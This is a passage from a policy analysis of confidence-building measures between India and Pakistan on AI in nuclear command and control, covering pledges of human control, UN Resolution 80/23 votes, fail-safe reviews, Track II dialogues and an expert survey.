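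The pause helps most when the least time is left, and India and Pakistan could each adopt it without the other's agreement. But if an attack is real, a delay of even a few seconds may let some of it through, and an attacker who knew about the rule could open with something that looked like an accident. A commander who expected a raid would also be tempted to switch the pause off, so it might not be in place during the kind of crisis it was designed for.

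A stray missile leaves almost no time for a warning. In March 2022, a hotline call could hardly have reached the right Pakistani officer before India's BrahMos landed, but it could still have spared Pakistan two days of wondering whether the launch was deliberate.

### Pledges that people will decide

The model for a pledge on nuclear weapons comes from a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

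Khan proposes that India and Pakistan publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and rule out delegating launch authority to autonomous systems. The BASIC participants discussed separate national commitments, which would need no negotiation, and a joint commitment with the five permanent members of the Security Council. Some thought separate pledges were not politically viable unless those five made theirs first. Another suggestion was that the Non-Aligned Movement, to which both countries belong, demand the same assurance from every nuclear-armed state.

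India has already said much of what a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons would contain. On 24 February, it told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (India, 2026). It also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and said that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI generally.

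Pakistan has presented its position on AI and nuclear weapons as a rule for all states. At the Security Council in November 2026, its ambassador said that decisions on nuclear use "must remain under human control", as quoted in Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). The ambassador added that no state should ever use AI to target nuclear command systems (NC3). Pakistan had made both points in an earlier submission to the UN. In it, Pakistan urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control over nuclear use. It also proposed there that the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a commitment not to replace human judgement in those decisions and a ban on using AI to target NC3 or manipulate its data.

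A joint statement that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons would mostly repeat what both governments have said separately. A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be harder to include because India's statement contains nothing similar. A statement limited to human control therefore has the best chance of being agreed.

### The votes on Resolution 80/23

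Both countries agreed on the principle, but neither supported the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. Mexico sponsored the text, which became Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This goes further than the Biden–Xi sentence, which concerns only the final decision.

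The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

India abstained in the committee and explained why on 3 November, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It repeated that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it called AI in NC3 "a very complex subject" that needed more deliberation, partly because states do not share an understanding of the concepts. It also believed AI could improve NC3 and objected to stigmatising a whole technology.

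In *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, the Indian analyst Ballawar (2026) instead attributes the abstention to a worry that the text neglected nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would fit India's usual behavior at the UN, but India did not give this reason in the committee, and its own explanation is better evidence of why it abstained.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states abstained or opposed the resolution, which would mean Pakistan did not support it either. That would seem inconsistent with Pakistan's speeches. Its UN submission suggests a possible motive. Pakistan wants the nuclear side of military AI handled in the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions require consensus and a majority cannot outvote it. Pakistan explained its vote to the committee, according to Reaching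 Critical Will.

Russia voted against the resolution and made the bluntest objection. Its delegate argued in the committee that there is no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations, according to another United Nations transcript. India made a milder version of the same point. The criticism is fair when applied to the resolution's demand for control over whole NC3 systems, which contain thousands of automatic functions that nobody wants to run by hand. It is weaker against a promise that a person will make the final decision.

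### What a pledge would leave open

The Biden–Xi promise does not cover the systems that detect an attack, estimate its size or recommend a response. A prime minister could keep the promise by personally giving the order to launch nuclear weapons, yet do so because of a software error. For example, a warning system might mistake a salvo of conventional missiles for a nuclear attack, and a decision aid might then advise immediate retaliation.

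Pakistan's own submission describes how this could happen. People may follow a machine's flawed advice (automation bias), an adversary may tamper with the machine's training data, or an early-warning system may malfunction. The BASIC participants added that a decision aid might recommend escalation because its objective was to win the crisis. They accepted that a declaration like the one by the United States and China would not remove these dangers.

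France and the United Kingdom have made a broader pledge, which the Assembly noted in Resolution 80/23, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and advice. India and Pakistan could adopt the same wording, though India might hesitate because it is interested in using AI to improve NC3. The word "involvement" is also vague enough to cover an officer who approves every alert in two seconds.

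No outsider could verify either version of the pledge. A state's procedures for ordering a nuclear launch are among its most closely guarded secrets, and neither India nor Pakistan would show them to the other. A government could also change its procedures after making the pledge without its rival finding out.

Khan replies that even a declaration clarifies where the limits lie. Australia's delegate argued similarly in support of Resolution 80/23, saying that it signals a continuing expectation of openness about nuclear policy. This argument has some merit. Officials who opposed automating part of the launch process could cite a published promise, and a later government that wanted to drop it would have to do so openly or lie. But neither country has shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so they would give up almost nothing by promising not to, and each would therefore learn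 little from the other's promise. A pledge that also covered warning systems would mean more because it would be harder to keep.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government looks for weaknesses in its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. APLN's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with four other organisations, warns about AI in attack warning and threat assessment, which the Biden–Xi formula omits. APLN's *Group Statement* explains that the signatories want the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to endorse such reviews jointly. India and Pakistan are outside that group, but each could still review its own safeguards, including its warning systems, without promising anything to the other.

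American and Pakistani experts and officials discussed how this might work at an online workshop on 20–21 May 2026, described in NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). It was the second such meeting and the first at Track 1.5 level. The participants agreed that a review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification, and that a government need not publish the findings.

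The United States has carried out two reviews of its nuclear force, in 1990–92 and 2022–24, and the workshop drew two rules from them. Reviewers should not hold operational jobs in the force, so that they see it with fresh eyes. People who disclose a weakness need assurance that they won't be punished and that their disclosures will stay secret. The participants also wanted reviewers to examine misinformation, misread signals and how people work with machines, as well as faulty equipment, and to ask how small failures might combine in a crisis.

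A government could start with one part of the system, such as the software that sorts radar warnings, and widen the review later. It would also have to repeat the review as AI changes. The second American review covered AI, but participants suggested updating the AI part because the technology has changed so much since 2024.

According to the workshop summary, Pakistan already has safeguards and internal scrutiny, including a system that pools information to respond quickly to incidents. But different institutions look after the weapons and the military nuclear material, and only a few people see the risks across the whole system from day to day. A review could bring those views together, though the summary does not report that Pakistan has agreed to one. The organisers plan another meeting in 2027.

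India did not mention a fail-safe review in its February 2026 statement. The closest measure it included was a domestic framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on principles including reliability, safety and transparency. That framework could help reviewers test a warning system, but India did not say whether it applies to nuclear command. India has also shown that it will investigate its own failures, and its inquiry into the accidental BrahMos launch ended in three dismissals. A fail-safe review, however, depends on officers reporting problems before an accident, and they are less likely to do so if they expect to lose their jobs.

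Secrecy makes these reviews acceptable to governments, but it also limits how much they can reassure a rival. The Biden administration released nothing from the 2022–24 review, partly so that other states would not feel bound to publish theirs. If India secretly fixed a dangerous flaw in its warning software, both countries would be safer, but Pakistan would be no more reassured. India and Pakistan could each announce that they had completed a review without releasing the findings.

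## Who has made the proposals, and whether the two governments would accept them

Most of the proposals come from academics, think-tank researchers and retired officials who meet abroad at unofficial dialogues. Some used to work for the governments they hope to persuade. According to biographies in BASIC's 2025 report, Adil Sultan, a co-author of its chapter on policy proposals, spent more than 14 years at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division. Another co-author, Hina Pandey, was a consultant to the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry for more than three years.

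The call for talks on new technologies is older than the current interest in AI. In June 2010 the Ottawa Dialogue, a Track II series led by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, met in Copenhagen and recommended five steps, Rediff reported. One was for India and Pakistan to start discussing the implications of introducing new technologies. The others were a shared glossary of nuclear terms, the lowest possible alert levels in peacetime, nuclear risk reduction centres, and adding cruise missiles to the missile-test agreement. Jones had recruited sceptics as well as supporters, and said the participants could not control what governments did with the ideas. Sixteen years later there is no sign of official talks on new technologies.

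### The expert survey of 2024

The most detailed evidence of what Indian and Pakistani specialists think comes from BASIC's project, which the British government funded. In July and August 2024, BASIC sent a questionnaire to 109 people, and 44 replied, of whom 20 were Pakistani, 13 were Indian and 11 were from outside South Asia. They rated eleven technologies, including four uses of AI, for their effect on preventing India–Pakistan crises and on managing crises once they begin. The scale ran from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral. These are the average scores for AI, with two missile technologies for comparison.

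| Technology | Prevention: Indians | Prevention: Pakistanis | Prevention: others | Management: Indians | Management: Pakistanis | Management: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command, communications and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
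| Ballistic missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

BASIC found signs that experts tended to judge a technology less harshly if their own country was ahead in it. India leads in missile defence, hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and Indian experts rated all three much more favourably than Pakistani experts did. The AI scores show little of this pattern. Indian and Pakistani averages differ by at most 0.5 on any use of AI, compared with 1.3 on hypersonic missiles. This is mildly encouraging for talks on AI, since the two groups start with similar worries.

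Every group worried more about AI for information warfare, including deepfakes and automated propaganda, than about the other uses of AI. It was also the only technology in which Indians and Pakistanis each thought the other country was ahead. BASIC's explanation is that governments show off missiles but accuse each other of disinformation. One participant at a later meeting suggested that this shared fear could be the starting point for a joint measure.

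The survey also found that experts generally viewed more mature technologies more negatively. All three groups gave clearly positive scores only to quantum technology for command and surveillance, which neither military has come close to fielding. If the pattern holds, opinions about military AI will become more negative as the two forces adopt it, which is a reason to talk early. But the pattern is based on eleven technologies, and multiple-warhead missiles do not fit it.

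None of these numbers is very reliable. BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the respondents, and people could skip questions. Each Indian average comes from at most 13 people, so one person with strong views could move it by a few tenths of a point.

### The meetings in Manama and Istanbul

BASIC then brought Indians and Pakistanis together in Manama, Bahrain, in November 2024 to test the survey results in conversation. One participant said that their country was developing quantum computing only to protect itself against cyberattacks, so the other side had nothing to fear. A participant from the other country pointed out that the same technology would make a state much better at launching cyberattacks.

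BASIC calls the first speaker's attitude a "peaceful/defensive self-image". People who are sure their own country means no harm assume the rival knows this, so they read the rival's alarm as pretence or hostility. India describes its missile defences as protection, but Pakistan fears India could strike first and then use them to intercept any missiles Pakistan fired back. Pakistan describes its multiple-warhead missiles as a defensive answer to India's build-up, but India sees them as a threat.

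A government that thinks its intentions are obvious will see little need to explain a new AI system, and the other government will not believe much of what it does say, which limits any measure that relies on explanation. Some participants at the second meeting, held in Istanbul in February 2025, rejected the diagnosis altogether. They thought the rivalry came from real clashes of interest, which made distrust, secrecy and hedging sensible. Even if they are right, neither country gains from a war that starts with a false alarm, so there is still a case for measures against accidents, though less reason to expect them to improve relations.

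Participants in Istanbul agreed most clearly that it would be dangerous ever to remove people from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They feared that an algorithm could exaggerate or misread a threat and leave no time for anyone to step in. They did not want to keep AI out altogether, because they thought it could help leaders analyse a fast-moving crisis. They also agreed that both countries' NC3 was vulnerable to cyberattack.

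Indians and Pakistanis disagreed about what India's technology is for. Pakistanis worried about a growing imbalance, and Indians answered that India was responding to China. Each side also suspected the other's main partner of supplying advanced technology, although the discussion suggested that Pakistan gets less from China than many people assume. They also disagreed about what "emerging technologies" means. Some took the term to mean new inventions, and others took it to mean new military uses for existing ones.

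The Indians and Pakistanis also disagreed about a proposal for international rules modelled on Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. The proposal would apply the same approach to companies and individuals developing new technologies. Participants agreed that it could help stop outsiders from using deepfakes to start a crisis, but the two sides could not agree on whether it was feasible.

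The main proposal for continuing the dialogue was a joint working group of technical experts and policymakers, at Track II or Track 1.5 level, concerned only with emerging technologies. It would discuss definitions, develop a regional strategy and try to clear up misunderstandings about how each military uses AI. The suggested model is the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with compliance questions under the American–Soviet arms control agreements of the 1970s. The comparison is loose because the working group, unlike the commission, would have no agreements to interpret and no official standing.

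The Pakistani analyst Usama Nizamani had already suggested a more practical version at the Stimson Center's *Visiting Fellow Research Roundtable* (2024). Each side would first run its own war games to learn which of the other's uses of drones, precision weapons and AI would cross its red lines. The two sides would then meet unofficially to discuss their concerns. Neither side would have to disclose its exact red lines, and each could run its war games without waiting for the other.

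### Dialogues since May 2025

Participants in Manama expressed confidence that India and Pakistan's "culture of restraint" in crises would continue, but the two countries were fighting within weeks of BASIC publishing its report in April 2025.

Unofficial contacts resumed quickly. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, held Track 1.5 meetings in London in July 2025 and in Muscat in October, according to The Financial Express (2026), which drew on a Hindustan Times report. Pakistan, unlike India, sent serving military officers to the London meeting. In December, experts met in Thailand for the Chao Track, formerly the Chaophraya Dialogue. Pakistan's Jinnah Institute runs it with the Council for Strategic and Defence Research in New Delhi. The institute's *The Chao Track II* (2022) describes it as the longest consistently running Track II dialogue between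 the two countries. The dialogue's October 2024 session covered "emerging security challenges", according to the institute's *The Chao Track* (2024).

Another group met in Doha in February 2026. Participants told ThePrint (*India-Pakistan held 3 rounds of Track II talks after Op Sindoor*, 2026) that by then the dialogues had shifted from settling disputes to stopping fights from escalating, and that Pakistan's army had taken more formal control over who attended and what they said. This makes the Pakistani side less independent, but it also means Indian participants are hearing something close to the army's view.

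Indians and Pakistanis held talks on crisis management in both Colombo and Bangkok in June 2026, according to *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (Daily FT, 2026). The Indians in Colombo included General M. M. Naravane, a former army chief, and Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of the ruling party. Pakistan's group included Sajjad Haider Khan, a serving foreign ministry official. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) reported that Indian foreign ministry officials also attended, but Indian government sources denied this to NDTV.

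The Colombo talks reportedly covered terrorism, water, crisis communication and ways to avoid escalation. Neither NDTV nor Yousaf mentions AI, nor does ThePrint in its account of the earlier rounds. Proposals about hotlines would fit easily into such an agenda, but a debate about how to define an autonomous weapon would not.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, dismissed the Colombo meeting on 29 June. He said that private events without official involvement "don't hold much value" (IANS, *No official involvement, holds no value*, 2026) and that "we really take no cognisance of these events" (NDTV). In private the government seems more interested. ThePrint reports that delegations from some of the dialogues brief senior Indian national security officials. Ideas about AI can therefore reach the Indian government through these briefings, but the delegates cannot negotiate.

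Opinion in India is divided. Dattatreya Hosabale, a senior figure in the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation close to the ruling party, said in 2026 that India should stay open to dialogue. Raksha Anirveda's *Track Dialogue* (2026), a commentary published that July, argued that India should avoid such talks. In Pakistan, most of the pressure is for more contact. The Friday Times' *Reviving The Indo-Pakistan Peace Process* (2026) called in late November for official and unofficial talks to resume.

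### How the 2021 ranking has held up

In September 2021, seven months after the two armies reaffirmed their ceasefire, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*. Saalman and Topychkanov (2021) drew on interviews and workshops with experts from India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States. They sorted the proposed measures into three groups ranked by viability, but did not rank the measures within each group.

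| Measure | Placing by Saalman and Topychkanov in 2021 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral consultations on how AI and autonomous weapons affect nuclear risk | More viable | The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025. India abstained and Pakistan apparently did not support it. |
| India–Pakistan hotlines | Moderately viable | India used neither hotline after its accidental missile launch in 2022. The armies used theirs to end the fighting in May 2025. |
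| Advance notice of exercises, deployments and launches | Moderately viable | The missile-test agreement continues without cruise missiles. |
| Promises not to target key sites, including by cyber means | Moderately viable | The 1988 agreement continues. Only unofficial groups and analysts have proposed a bilateral cyber ban. |
| Multilateral forums on cyberattacks against NC3 | Moderately viable | Pakistan has proposed negotiating a ban on using AI to target NC3. India has made no similar proposal. |
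| Exchanges between liaison officers at the two nuclear command centres | Less viable | Neither government has shown any public interest. |

Saalman and Topychkanov's reasons for placing the measures where they did remain sound. They doubted that intelligence concerns would allow active-duty officers to work with the other side's nuclear command. They warned that a hotline has limited value if nobody with authority answers it, and a few months later India did not call at all. They identified attribution as the unsolved problem with cyberattacks, and it is still unsolved.

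The "more viable" label for AI consultations should be treated with caution. Most of the measures in that group are talks, and several were included because unofficial versions already existed. Such consultations are easy to hold because they commit nobody to anything. The votes at the UN show how much harder it is to go beyond talks, even on a principle that both governments say they accept.

Saalman and Topychkanov also rated threat-assessment exercises as more viable if they used invented scenarios than if they replayed real crises such as Balakot. An invented scenario about a lost drone and an automated air-defence system could avoid the dispute over who did what in May 2025.

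### No official talks

There is no public record of expert-level nuclear talks between India and Pakistan since 2012, so even a proposal that both governments liked would have no regular meeting at which to discuss it. In June 2026 Misri said that all channels to Pakistan were closed (Singh, 2026, *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected*). The two countries had still exchanged their lists of nuclear installations as usual that January. Officials can carry out an existing agreement like this one during a freeze, without the negotiations that a new one would require.

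The May 2025 ceasefire did not restore much confidence. The European Union's asylum agency notes that small-arms fire continued afterward and that each country accused the other of mismanaging its nuclear weapons. India has suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs the sharing of river water. The suspension gives Pakistan a reason to doubt that a new promise on cyberattacks or drones would survive the next crisis.

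Bashir Ali Abbas, an Indian researcher who helps organise the Chao Track, argued at the Stimson Center roundtable that measures to reduce risk can be worthwhile even if they don't lead to a political settlement. The 2021 ceasefire, for example, reduced the chance of a crisis without resolving the Kashmir dispute. But Abbas also said that states adopt CBMs only when both see a political incentive. In 2026 the Indian government has a political incentive not to adopt them, because it says that "terrorism and talks cannot go together".

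India is therefore unlikely to sign anything new with Pakistan soon. The measures most likely to be adopted are those each government can take alone, such as a pause rule for air defences or its own statement on human control. New uses for the DGMO hotline are the next most likely, since the two armies could probably arrange them without a treaty. A formal extension of the 1988 or 2005 agreement would have to wait for official talks.

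India's response to Pakistan's earlier offers does not suggest that a better proposal would be enough. Dawn (2025) recalls that Pakistan made risk-reduction proposals in 2012 and has since the 1990s promoted a wider "strategic restraint regime" covering nuclear restraint, the missile race and risk reduction. According to Dawn, India has consistently dismissed these ideas and called China "the primary threat". Dawn is a Pakistani newspaper, and its summary leaves out India's own 2011 proposal on cruise missiles. India's record suggests that it resists broad schemes that would tie its forces to Pakistan's, but has sometimes been willing to discuss small additions to existing measures.

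### China and India's technological lead

Indian experts told Saalman and Topychkanov that long-term progress on many confidence-building measures was unlikely unless China joined nuclear talks. The Chinese experts mostly opposed three-way talks, saying that China would have to take sides and acknowledge India and Pakistan as nuclear-weapon states. If India insists on Chinese participation and China refuses, Pakistan cannot remove the obstacle.

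The objection is strong against limits on weapons, because a promise to Pakistan not to deploy autonomous weapons would also leave India with fewer options against China. It is much weaker against exchanges of information. A call to Pakistan about a stray drone would not weaken India's position on the Chinese border, and the existing agreements have worked for decades without China. For wider questions, Saalman and Topychkanov rated separate China–India nuclear dialogues as more viable, since China objects less to two-way talks.

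Pakistan worries that India's lead in technology, helped by the United States, will make Indian leaders think they can control how far a crisis escalates. Pakistani participants told BASIC that India might then expect Pakistan to back down. India replies that its programmes are aimed at China. This is probably sincere, but Pakistan cannot rely on it because India could use most of these systems against Pakistan too.

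Nizamani, however, argued at the Stimson Center roundtable that drones, precision weapons and AI could help Pakistan make up for its weaker conventional forces, and pointed to Ukraine's use of such weapons against Russia. If that is right, Pakistan may become less willing to accept limits on drones and autonomous weapons, regardless of its position at the UN, and India might come to want such limits.

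### Whether the major powers must go first

BASIC reports that some participants in Istanbul wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to go first, because otherwise India and Pakistan might restrict technologies that are still developing in South Asia while more advanced states use them without rules. According to the policy chapter, lasting progress does depend on the five, but they distrust each other too much to lead.

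The argument is now much weaker for human control over nuclear weapons, because four of the five have endorsed the principle in some form, and India and Pakistan have stated it without waiting for Russia. It still holds for autonomous weapons and cyberattacks on NC3, because the five have made no comparable joint commitment.

The United States and China could change that. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists AI among the subjects for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. The same month, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI modelled on nuclear ones (*US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, The News International, 2026). This proposal is also unofficial. If Washington and Beijing adopted it, India would find it harder to argue that such measures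 are premature, though it could still refuse to discuss them with Pakistan.

The Istanbul participants also considered adding India and Pakistan to the five powers' talks on nuclear risk, with AI on the agenda. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, gives reasons for caution about discussing AI in the five powers' talks and at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, where old disputes already block progress. A state could refuse to discuss AI until it got what it wanted on something else, much as Russia has linked arms control to the war in Ukraine. Vague warnings about AI could also make governments more anxious to race ahead, and many nuclear diplomats do not know enough about the technology to say anything specific.

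Rand recommends separate meetings that include technical experts and begin with a narrow use of AI, such as analysing satellite images to verify agreements. AI in nuclear command would come later because it is too contentious and ill-defined. By this standard, the working group proposed in Istanbul would have the right members but far too broad an agenda, including AI, cyber, space and autonomous weapons. It could start by settling what an officer should report over the hotline when a military drone strays across the border, since that would not require India and Pakistan to agree on a definition of AI.
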